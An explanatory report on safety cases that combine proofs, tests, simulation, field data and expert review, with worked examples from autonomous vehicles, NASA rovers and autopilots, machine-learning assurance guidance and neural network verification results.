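# Safety cases that combine several kinds of evidence, and what each kind contributes

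## What a safety case is, and why one kind of evidence is seldom enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and more recently for vehicles and robots that contain AI. The developer must explain why the system is acceptably safe, and an assessor (a regulator or another body independent of the developer) judges whether the argument holds. Under the older, prescriptive route to approval, the developer instead follows a fixed process that the regulator assumes will produce a safe product.

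Authorities differ in how strongly they insist on safety cases. British regulation requires them for nuclear power, and the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard for military systems defines them much as above. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2010 that called for safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate. The form of safety cases for AI is still changing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that covers the whole system around the AI and treats safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy.

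### The parts of the argument

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied in the 1950s how people argue in practice. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the recogniser misses fewer than 1 sign in 1,000". Evidence is what ultimately supports the claim. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal (mathematical) analysis among its sources. The argument links the evidence to the claim. Its central part is the warrant, the stated reason why this evidence, or this set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

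In *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) asked a summer school to imagine a village whose only space for a football field is at the edge of a cliff. The village can put up a fence, but then has to ask how strong the fence is and whether it can withstand several players running into it at once.

His example can be extended into a small safety case. The top claim is that nobody falls off the cliff during a match. Two smaller claims support it: the fence holds when four adults hit it together, and nobody climbs over it. The village's evidence for the fence's strength is a load test, in which a spare panel held at twice the force that four players could exert. The warrant is that the spare panel is the same as the panels on the cliff. Then a builder points out that the testers bolted the panel to concrete, while the real posts stand in clay. This is a defeater, and it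 casts doubt on the step from the test result to the claim, not on the result itself. The village can remove it by pulling on a post that is already in the ground. The village may be unable to remove another defeater, that some hard winter will loosen the posts. If the village assesses that risk, accepts it and records the decision, the defeater becomes a residual doubt.

The load test doesn't show whether children climb the fence to fetch lost balls, so the village would have to watch a few matches to find out. The step from the two smaller claims to the top one also needs a warrant, namely that people can fall only by going through the fence or over it. To support that warrant, somebody must have checked for other ways to fall, such as through a gap beside the gate.

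Real safety cases have the same shape but many more claims, so engineers usually draw them, commonly in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York in the early 1990s, and its users standardised it in 2011. It shows claims as "goals", the way of breaking a goal down as a "strategy" and evidence as "solutions", with context and assumptions attached at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard uses, has the three elements in its name, plus side-claims that hold the warrants. Bloomfield and colleagues, who work with CAE, allow only five kinds of argument step, which earlier research identified in real safety cases. An engineer can make a vague claim precise ("the field is safe" becomes "nobody falls off the cliff"), split a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about an equivalent object, calculate or prove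 a value, or attach evidence directly. Either notation can represent the fence example, and what follows doesn't depend on the choice.

### Claims that no single method can settle

A heterogeneous safety case is one whose claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The word was in use by 2011, when it appeared in the title of a NASA report, *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011). The village needed such a case for a fence, as larger systems do, because claims differ in kind and a method that settles one kind may be useless for another.

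A safety case may include a claim that something never happens, such as that a robot arm never moves while its guard door is open. A thousand successful tests cannot prove this, because the arm could still move the next time the door is open. Showing that a behaviour never occurs requires exhaustive verification, which covers every behaviour of a model of the system. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that no amount of testing or simulation can replace it.

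The claim that a recogniser misses fewer than 1 stop sign in 1,000 is about frequency, and proof does not work for it. Proving that a recogniser finds stop signs would require writing down exactly which arrangements of pixels are stop signs. Bloomfield and colleagues judge the available proof techniques inapplicable to perception software for this reason. The evidence must instead come from counting errors on inputs that occur in the same proportions as in real use.

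Showing that a system is "no worse than a human" requires a figure for human performance as well as the system's. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) considered an underwater robot for inspecting pipelines and wind-farm cables. They thought the average performance of human divers and remote operators was a promising basis for the safety target, but warned that records of that performance may be lacking. Records do exist for driving, but it is hard to choose the right figure from them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman pointed out on a mailing list (Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that the human accident rate varies considerably with circumstances and is hard to determine.

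The claim "we have found all the hazards" is the hardest to support, because it is a claim that a list is complete. The usual approach is a structured workshop called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through every flow of material or data in the system and asks what would happen if it came too late, in the wrong amount, or not at all. The result depends on who takes part. Reports from operation can reveal hazards the team missed, but they can't show that none remain. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) also questions the definition of a safety case because it refers to a given environment, while autonomous vehicles work in surroundings that change and that nobody has fully defined.

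Another, simpler reason to combine kinds of evidence is that the parts of a system differ. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) is a case study of a simulated Mars rover that chooses the order in which to visit its waypoints, given high wind at some and radiation at others. The researchers applied different verification techniques to different critical components and at different levels of abstraction. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) makes the more general point that autonomous systems have such varied components that a single unifying verification tool is unlikely.

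### What each method takes for granted

Even for a single claim, one method is seldom enough, because each method relies on an assumption it cannot check. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) provide the fullest collection of examples here in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, which describes faults they had seen in real safety arguments, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. They sort the arguments by the approach each relied on: conformance to a safety standard not written for autonomy, a record of past use ("proven in use"), field testing, simulation, and formal verification.

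Excerpts from the paper on Koopman's blog show how each approach depends on something outside it. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) points out that even a perfect simulator does not tell anyone which events to simulate. That knowledge has to come from the road, though ordinary cars with human drivers can collect much of it. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a rare situation may break one of them, which only observation of the real world would reveal. A record of past use counts only if the new use resembles the old. The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight failed, although its inertial navigation system had a good record on Ariane 4. Conformance to a standard counts only if the standard covers the danger in question, and US federal motor vehicle standards deal mainly with mechanical and electrical matters and barely cover software.

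A system can pass a test by chance. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a vehicle that avoids a pedestrian in a test. The vehicle may have detected the pedestrian, or its path planner may have a random element that happened to choose a path around that spot. The test result is the same in both cases, but the difference matters for every later pedestrian, so someone has to examine how the vehicle reached its decision.

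Field testing offers the clearest example of how one kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another. When engineers fix a fault found on the road, the fix may introduce a new fault, so on field evidence alone the miles driven before it no longer count. Kane and colleagues allow for a "hybrid" argument, in which a rigorous engineering analysis of the change supports the claim that it disturbed nothing else. The earlier miles then keep some of their value as evidence.

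All this is practitioners' experience, which is good evidence that such faults occur in serious projects but doesn't show how common they are. The paper has still been influential. Dong and colleagues say they concur with it that "credible safety cases require a heterogeneous approach", so their remark is an endorsement and should not count as a second finding. Their underwater robot example contributes more, because it uses three methods, none of which could have replaced another. A HAZOP showed that a misclassified object could lead to a collision. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, lets the engineers work back from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable rate of misclassification. A statistical assessment then estimates the trained network's actual rate of misclassification.

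Enough evidence of one kind could, in principle, support some claims on its own. If a car has driven far enough without killing anyone, nobody needs a proof that it rarely kills people. But showing with 95% confidence that a car matches the human rate in the United States, one death per 85 million miles, takes 255 million miles without a death. Lorenzo Strigini, who made the general argument with Bev Littlewood in 1993, repeated it in the same mailing-list thread (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He holds that with accident-free driving as the only evidence, one must wait a long time before claiming a level of safety acceptable on public roads. Koopman added that each software update may invalidate the experience so far, and updates may arrive weekly. The objection to relying on mileage alone is therefore mainly that the system will have changed before enough miles have been driven,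 which is a practical problem.

### The costs of a mixed case

Safety cases are already hard to read, and mixing kinds of evidence makes them harder. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained of GSN charts yards long that had become an end in themselves, and of arguments that started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. In a mixed case, one assessor must also follow a proof, a confidence bound and the minutes of a hazard workshop, and few people know all three well. Mixing evidence also makes more work for the developer. Dong and colleagues found that they could not turn HAZOP results directly into fault trees, since one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. They first had to write out each chain of events from cause to accident, an extra step that can contain its own mistakes.

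The worst mistakes tend to occur where two methods meet. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, rates each hazard partly by its "controllability", or how well a competent driver could cope if the equipment failed. If the power assistance to the brakes fails, for instance, the driver can press harder. Relying on the driver in this way generally lowers the integrity that the standard requires of the component. Suppose another company then fits a self-driving kit and removes the driver. The kit may have a sound safety case, as the original car did, but the car's case relied on a driver who is no longer there. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) gives this example and adds that the kit's makers may not have access to the safety analysis behind the car, and so have to guess what the driver was supposed to do.

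Sometimes the gap between the evidence and the claim comes from the meaning of a word. An image classifier is "robust" if small changes to a picture do not change its answer, and there are good methods for measuring that. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier which answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust. Its robustness score is correct, but it doesn't support a claim about reliability until someone also checks the answers against the truth. Gaps can also remain when a project combines many kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists a project on a robot that grasps debris in orbit, whose engineers used formal models, deductive proof, monitoring during operation, simulation and physical tests. The project's entry still includes the transfer from simulation to hardware among its open problems.

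Finally, several weak pieces of evidence can look strong together. Some of the arguments that Kane and colleagues describe simply assumed that a vehicle's different means of perception fail independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss is 1 in a million, but if fog defeats both, it could be close to 1 in 1,000. Evidence can share a weakness in the same way. If a simulation campaign, a track test and an expert review all used the same list of scenarios, none of them would cover an event missing from that list, even though they look like three separate supports for a claim. The assessor will find this out only by asking where each team got its scenarios.

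## How each claim is matched to a method and to its evidence

Developers often put a safety case together only after they have built and tested the system. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this "after-the-fact assurance" among the weaknesses of current practice, along with confirmation bias. Developers who work this way are tempted to write whichever claims the existing test reports support. It is safer to write the claim first, choose a method that suits it, and then collect the evidence.

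### From the claim to the method

The first step is to word the claim so that it can be tested. Assurance 2.0, a framework for rigorous safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, asks for precise claims that each assert one thing. A claim may include a probability, for instance that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) rewrite a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identifies the pedestrians on or near the crossing "in their correct position". An engineer cannot test this until "correct" is defined numerically. The rewritten requirement for the neural network allows each box the detector draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold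 the whole person. An engineer can test this, but a detector that drew no boxes would pass, so the developer also needs a requirement that limits missed pedestrians.

The developer then works out what kind of claim it is, and can do this by asking what would show it to be false. A single bad case refutes a claim that something always holds, while a claim about frequency fails only if bad cases occur too often. A claim relative to a baseline can fail because the baseline changed, even if the system did not. A claim about a cause ("the crashes came from a memory leak, which the update removed") is in doubt if the crashes return or if another explanation fits the observations equally well. A claim of completeness fails if someone identifies a missing item.

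Everyday claims often mix these kinds. For example, "The car always stops for pedestrians" combines a claim about how often the detector misses someone with a claim that the brakes always come on when it reports a person. The developer has to split the claim because sampled tests suit the detector part and proof may suit the brake part.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes the choice of method as a search for a strategy, which might be a laboratory test, a computer simulation or a consultation with experts. It also says that confidence in a claim depends on the justification for the step from premises to claim, as well as on the premises themselves, so the developer writes down that justification (the warrant) too. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds that evidence must also discriminate between the claim and its alternatives,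 so there is little point in running a test that would give the same result if the claim were false. How well evidence discriminates can be measured.

Finally, the developer records what the method assumes and names the claim in the safety case that covers each assumption. In the AMLAS guidance, for example, the argument about a machine-learning component rests on the explicit assumption that the engineers of the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements. The people who build the component can't check this, so the guidance assigns the full argument to the safety case for the overall system. If that safety case has no such argument, the assumption is unsupported. This happened with the self-driving kit, which removed the driver on whom the car's own safety case relied.

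### What was measured and what is useful

Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about something measured, which records what the evidence is, from a claim about something useful, which states what the evidence means for the system. People tend to treat these as one claim when they attach evidence.

Suppose a team tests a sign recogniser on 20,000 photographs of signs and it misses 4. Few people would dispute that measurement, but the useful claim is that the recogniser misses fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 on the roads where the cars will drive. The measured rate of 1 in 5,000 is well below that limit, but it supports the claim only if the photographs resemble what the cars' cameras will see, and the test result provides no evidence that they do.

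Proofs need the same step. Mathematicians can prove that a network's answer for a particular picture stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. But as Hawkins and colleagues observe, users learn little from this about how well the network performs in rain.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls a description of the evidence an "evidential claim" and notes that a further step is often needed to link it to a claim about the system. One document may support two separate claims, which saves work, but a flaw in the document then weakens both claims.

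*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting the usual argument into a safety argument for why the system is safe and a confidence argument for why the structure and basis of the safety argument can be trusted. Anyone who marks a link in the safety argument with an "assurance claim point" must supply a confidence argument for that link. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) gives the standard example: a safety argument that covers every hazard on a list needs a confidence argument that the list is complete. It also proposes similar marks for links to a separate argument about safety in operation.

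*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, places six such marks around the claim that a machine-learning model meets its safety requirements in the defined operating context. The marks are attached to the requirements, the description of the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. For each item, the developer lists the qualities it should have and shows which activity secured each quality. Data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For a component that reads scans from UK hospitals, "complete" might mean that the data come from all four models of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four.

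That is much better than an unexplained reference to "representative data", but it still doesn't show that there were enough scans from each machine, or what happens when a hospital buys a fifth model. Confidence arguments also depend on assumptions, so at some point the developer has to stop and record what remains as a residual doubt.

### A worked example: driving on the highway

The example in this table, including its numbers, is made up. A company wants to argue that its automated driving function is safe enough for highways, and its safety case includes these five claims.

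| Claim | Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | Who covers the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner never starts a lane change into a gap shorter than the safe distance | Proof | No input that the model of the planner allows leads to such a lane change | Reported positions of other cars are right to within 0.5 m; the running code matches the model | Perception team, with sampled tests of position error; software team, with checks of the code against the model |
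| The sign recogniser misses fewer than 1 speed-limit sign in 1,000 | Sampled tests | 4 misses on 20,000 photographs | The photographs have the same mix of weather, light and roads as real use | Data team, which compares them with recordings from ordinary cars |
| In sudden fog, the driver is back in control before the sensors fail | Simulation | The warning came at least 10 seconds before sensor failure in all 5,000 simulated runs | Simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does; drivers take over within 10 seconds | Sensor team, with tests in a fog chamber; for the drivers, nobody yet |
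| The function causes no more injuries per million km than human drivers do on the same roads | Field data | The injury rates of a supervised fleet and of human drivers over the recorded distance | The two groups drove in similar conditions; the software has not changed since; the supervisors did not prevent the injuries | Statisticians, who match the trips; release team, which analyses each change; for the supervisors, a review of every intervention |
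| The hazard list omits nothing that would call for a change in the design | Expert review | Six specialists, working separately, had nothing to add | Between them, they know the kinds of trouble that occur on highways | Operations team, which reopens the list after any new kind of incident |

The last column matters most because it shows where evidence is missing. In the fog row, "Nobody yet" means that the company has no evidence on how fast drivers take over, and a thousand more simulated runs would not provide any. The company needs a trial with real people who have been sitting idle for an hour.

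The claim in the planner row includes the word "never", which the proof supports only if the reported positions are accurate. The perception team can support that accuracy only with sampled tests, which give a frequency of errors. Because the planner claim depends on that frequency, it must be stated as a frequency too. If the position error exceeds 0.5 m in up to 1 in 10,000 lane changes, the company can claim that unsafe lane changes are rarer than about 1 in 10,000, but not that they never happen.

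Following the last column from row to row can also show whether the support is circular. If the data team had picked its recordings by looking for the situations on the hazard list, and the specialists had relied on those recordings to judge the list, the two rows would have no support except each other.

### A rover with three requirements

Real projects leave more cells open. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues designed an inspection rover's navigation system and used several formal tools to argue that it was safe. The team, mainly from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, invented the rover for the study, though some had experience with robots for nuclear, offshore and space work. The rover explores a square grid of known size indoors, drives to every spot hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and returns to its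 charger when necessary.

Their hazard analysis produced 25 hazards. The top two were losing the rover and ending the inspection before the rover had visited every hot spot. The team derived three requirements from these: the rover shall not run out of battery, shall not collide with an obstacle, and shall visit all reachable hot spots. They broke these down into 28 component requirements and wrote each one in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into logic. Writing them this way raised many questions about the meaning of requirements that had looked straightforward.

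To check the system as a whole, the team used CoCoSim, another NASA tool, with a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a model for a violation. They assumed that each component meets its own specification and checked whether those specifications together guarantee the system requirement. Checking the battery requirement, which involved only two components, took under 20 seconds. The hot-spot requirement involved a loop between components, and checking it took minutes on a 3 by 3 grid and hours on a 4 by 4 grid. On larger grids, the check had not finished after several days. The team couldn't verify the collision requirement at the system level, partly because they had no model of the vision component.

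They then used Event-B, a method in which an engineer builds a mathematical model and proves its properties, mostly with automatic help. They proved that the planning component never produces a route through a square that contains a known obstacle. The proof was about a general planner and did not search through the states of one grid, so the size of the grid did not matter.

The usual way to combine formal tools is to write a translator between them, which is difficult and needs its own assurance. This team instead combined the results in the safety case, which they built with NASA's AdvoCATE tool. In it, four claims support the battery requirement: the formal version of the requirement means the same as the English one, CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, the different versions of the design are consistent, and the result is valid. People had to support some of these claims by checking the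 restricted English against the original sentence and, where no automatic check existed, comparing the versions of the design by hand. A claim with "proof" in its method column can therefore depend quite heavily on careful human review.

The team's proofs cover only part of what the useful claims require. They proved that no planned route crosses an obstacle on the map. To avoid collisions, the rover also needs a vision system that puts every obstacle on the map and software that locates the rover accurately. The team wrote that everything depends on the accuracy of that location, which they left to physical testing. The claim about hot spots holds for grids up to 4 by 4, so a developer with a larger grid must either restrict the claim or argue separately that larger grids bring no new behaviour. The team called the safety case interim because there was no complete implementation.

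The team's methods also changed the design. The team replaced each square's pair of coordinates with a single index, which the tools handled more easily, and made components report values the checks needed, such as the remaining battery power. Such changes are a reason to choose methods early. Specialists in formal methods and in safety cases had to work closely together to combine the results, and the team admits that they did most of this ad hoc.

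### Letting software assemble the argument

Software can do part of the work of connecting claims to evidence. Denney and colleagues tried this at NASA on the autopilot of the Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft. They wrote the upper part of the safety case by hand, from the hazard analysis down to the claims that the autopilot correctly computes its commands to the ailerons and elevators. The tool AutoCert then analysed the code and produced the formulas that had to be true for each claim to hold. Automatic theorem provers proved all 51 formulas for the ailerons and all 13 for the elevators. Another program turned the chain of reasoning into safety-case claims and attached them below the handwritten ones.

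In this way the software generated 152 of the 220 claims. The claims concern only 51 lines of code, 47 of which were verified. The hazard analysis covered 14 failure hazards, and the safety case developed claims for 2 of them. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of how much of an aircraft a safety case covers. The team also had not yet validated the mathematical rules that the provers relied on.

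The assembly did handle one kind of assumption well. AutoCert assumes that functions from the code library meet their specifications. The generated safety case lists these functions and can record whether an engineer inspected or tested each one, with a pointer to the report.

A smaller example in the same report shows how much the methods depend on one another. The autopilot needs the correct angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Denney and colleagues split this into three claims: that the air-data probe delivers correct values, that the formula is right and that the code implements the formula. They supported the first claim with wind-tunnel calibration and the manufacturer's failure figures, the second with an expert review of the formula, and the third with a proof about the code. If the experts had approved a wrong formula, the proof would still have held, but the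 code would have computed the wrong angle.

### Testing and proof for components that learn

Neither NASA study verified a component that had learned its behaviour from data. AMLAS covers such components in six stages, from scoping the safety case to deployment. In the fifth stage, verification, developers must justify their choice of methods.

Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on the model, carried out by people sufficiently independent of the developers. Their argument pattern marks the choice between testing and formal verification "at-least-1", so a developer may use either or both, and may add other approaches. The developer must justify the choice of methods in writing and, if it includes formal verification, must separately justify that the formal properties capture what the requirement intended. Testing also requires supporting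 claims that the data cover the operating environment well enough and that the test platform resembles the real one. Formal verification requires a claim that the formal model represents both the trained network and its surroundings.

These are the right questions, but the guidance gives less help in answering them. It leaves the claims about the test platform and the formal model undeveloped, and it sets no standard for a sufficient justification. A developer could satisfy the pattern by writing "testing only, because formal methods do not scale to this network". That would often be true, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, because current techniques can't handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

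The paper's worked example, a detector for road signs, combines both methods. The test set contains extra images from the extremes of the operating domain and combinations that trouble human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog is the main concern with this car's sensors, and the aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. A tool called DeepCert is used to find the fog level at which the detector first violates its requirement. Given a mathematical model of fog, the tool can verify that no fog below a certain level changes the classification of any image in the verification set. In the paper's illustrative plot, this limit is 0.5 on the model's scale. If the fog in normal operation stays below the limit, the developer can argue that the detector is robust enough.

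The proof covers every fog level up to the limit, which testing could never do, but only for the images in the set. It therefore depends on the same assumption as the tests, that those images represent the signs on real roads. It also depends on the artificial fog resembling real fog. No human driver takes part in the fog test, so any comparison with one has to be built into the requirement beforehand.

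AMLAS continues after verification because a model can change when it is built into the product. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The developers must record such differences in a log of deployment assumptions and rerun the verification on the actual hardware. Developers may also have to return to the hazard list once a system is in use, as the operations team in the highway table would. The developers of a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer had to do this when they met a hazard that their original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

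### A catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence

AMLAS was written for components such as image classifiers. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to cover a wider range of AI systems, including those built on language models. They sort claims into three groups. The first group asserts that a system is safe, either outright or relative to another system. The second asserts that it is safe under stated conditions. The third rests on what the system cannot or will not do, either because engineers blocked its access to a tool or because the model lacks the ability or refuses.

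Their catalogue pairs each type of argument with a form of reasoning. An argument that risk stays below a threshold is statistical, and a comparison with a baseline is inductive or statistical. An argument from the root cause of a failure is abductive (reasoning to the best explanation). Engineers list the possible causes, test to tell them apart, and show that the fix removed the actual cause. The catalogue also lists seven families of evidence, each with its own points to check. For formal verification, one point is whether the verified model matches the implemented system. For field data, the points include how recent the data are and whether anyone can trace them to a version of the system.

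The catalogue is a useful checklist that covers several of the kinds of claim described above, although it has no separate category for claims of completeness. It is less useful for choosing a method, because its categories overlap by design and one argument may belong to several. The labels can also make an argument look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues classify as deductive an argument with two premises: that a system follows a safety framework, and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The logic is valid, but an assessor would doubt the second premise.

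The review found three recurring weaknesses. Safety cases that claim a system is "no worse than" another often fail to say how well the other system was assured, or how large a difference would matter. Many do not state the quality of their evidence, such as how independent or recent it is. At most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after deployment.

A case study in the same paper shows that the first weakness is hard to avoid. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Bids have no objectively correct score, so Lee and colleagues compared how often the two reviewers in each pairing were inconsistent with each other. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with the AI, below a threshold of 5%. They concluded that the AI review could be safely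 adopted.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If each bid counts as either consistent or inconsistent, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 bids is less than half a bid. The threshold is also lenient, because an AI reviewer with an inconsistency rate of 4.9% would have passed despite having more than 1.5 times the human rate. The larger problem is that the top claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old, but the reported rates only measure agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a score that is unfair to the bidder. In the format of the highway table, "agreement between reviewers" would be listed under what the method establishes, with no entry for who shows that agreeing reviewers are also fair.

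## Formal proof and static analysis

A claim that something never happens calls for a proof. A formal proof about software shows that, in the model the engineers analysed, a stated property holds for every input that meets the stated assumptions. If the proof is machine-checked, a program has confirmed every step, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a simple example from lean-zip, a file compressor that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In one of the main theorems about it, the assumption is that the data is smaller than a gigabyte, and the property is that compressing and then decompressing the data gives back the original. The theorem doesn't apply to larger files. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so other theorems about the compressed format have to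 rule that out.

Static analysis also examines code without running it, but it usually looks for fixed kinds of fault, such as division by zero, and needs less human work. A sound analyser never misses a fault of the kind it looks for, because it tracks ranges that are certain to contain every possible value. Suppose a program reads a speed between 0 and 80, adds 1 to get a limit, and then divides by the limit minus the speed, which is always 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that the limit is between 1 and 81, and that the difference is between -79 and 81. Because that range includes 0, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot occur.

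*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) lists false alarms as the weakness of sound static analysis, and the amount of work modelling takes as the weakness of formal verification. If a sound analyser gives no warnings, that amounts to a proof that one kind of fault is absent. Many commercial analysers are deliberately unsound, to reduce false alarms, so a lack of warnings from them is much weaker evidence. A safety case that cites "static analysis, no findings" therefore has to state whether the analyser was sound.

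### From the hazard to the running code

Several steps connect a proof about a formula to a hazard in the world. Someone turns the hazard into a written requirement, the requirement into a formal property, and the system into a model, and the model must match the code that runs.

Basir, Denney and Fischer followed these steps for a spacecraft's navigation software in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*. One written requirement was that the software convert navigation data to an Earth-centred coordinate system. The corresponding formal property was that a particular output represents a rotation between that system and the spacecraft's own. The analysis could not identify the variable that carried this output, so an engineer had to supply the match and a reviewer had to check it. The proof also relied on the assumptions that the subsystem was switched on and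 that five decimal places were enough for a rate of rotation, and on mathematical axioms, some of which the safety case supported with tests. Basir and colleagues conclude that formal evidence is inadequate on its own and that the safety case must also justify these other steps.

The most basic failure is that nobody writes a requirement for a hazard. The blogger who examined lean-zip had an AI agent test it with malformed files in over 105 million runs and found no memory faults in the application code. But a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The crash came from the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

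Even when a requirement exists, the formal property may not capture it. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and prove security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the error appeared only when the code exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a standard SSH program. Philipp describes such errors as limits of proof, which they are, but the proofs for this module covered only run-time errors such as overflow, which could make the code crash. They did not check whether the keys were right. Listing the module in a safety case as "formally verified" would suggest that far more had been proved.

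The model may also differ from the real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system, on top of the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, and found a bug in that model. They also had to write their own memory model, which allows certain reorderings of reads and writes. The theorem would not apply to a processor that reorders them in other ways.

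Finally, the code that runs may differ from the code in the proof. Philipp's proofs are about source code, which an unverified compiler translates into machine code. Lean-zip depends on the C++ runtime library of Lean, the language its proofs are written in. The attack on lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in that library that affected every version of Lean up to that time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided having to trust the compiler by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled system. This took about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code.

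Even a very thorough proof leaves some properties unproven. Under the xv6 theorem, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. Similarly, a proof that an encryption routine computes the right answer doesn't rule out that its running time reveals the key. Philipp's agents had to check for this by measurement.

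### What verifiers prove about neural networks

With neural networks, the difficulty usually starts at the formal property, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Researchers mostly prove a substitute called local robustness. For an image x and a distance r, the property is:

for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than r, class(x′) = class(x)

Here class(x) is the answer the network scores highest. To prove the property, a verifier passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, much as a static analyser passes them through code. If the lowest possible score of the original answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer, this proves the property.

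Often the ranges are too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and the claim is that the result is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the result appears to lie between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove the claim. If the verifier treats x below 1 and x above 1 separately, the ranges become 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, and the claim holds in both cases. In the worst case, each further split doubles the number of cases. The best current tools still compute bounds and split the problem, but they use tighter, sloping bounds and run on graphics processors.

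An annual competition tests how well tools can verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows some of the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means that the tool found an input that violates the property.

| Network | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
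|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller for a small drone, 6 inputs | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Recognition of indoor objects under tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

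Whether a tool can prove a property depends on more than the network's size. The photo classifier is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although two of the three recognise over 95% of the German signs in their test data. The percentages in such a table are not estimates for ordinary use, because the people who propose the tasks often remove easy cases.

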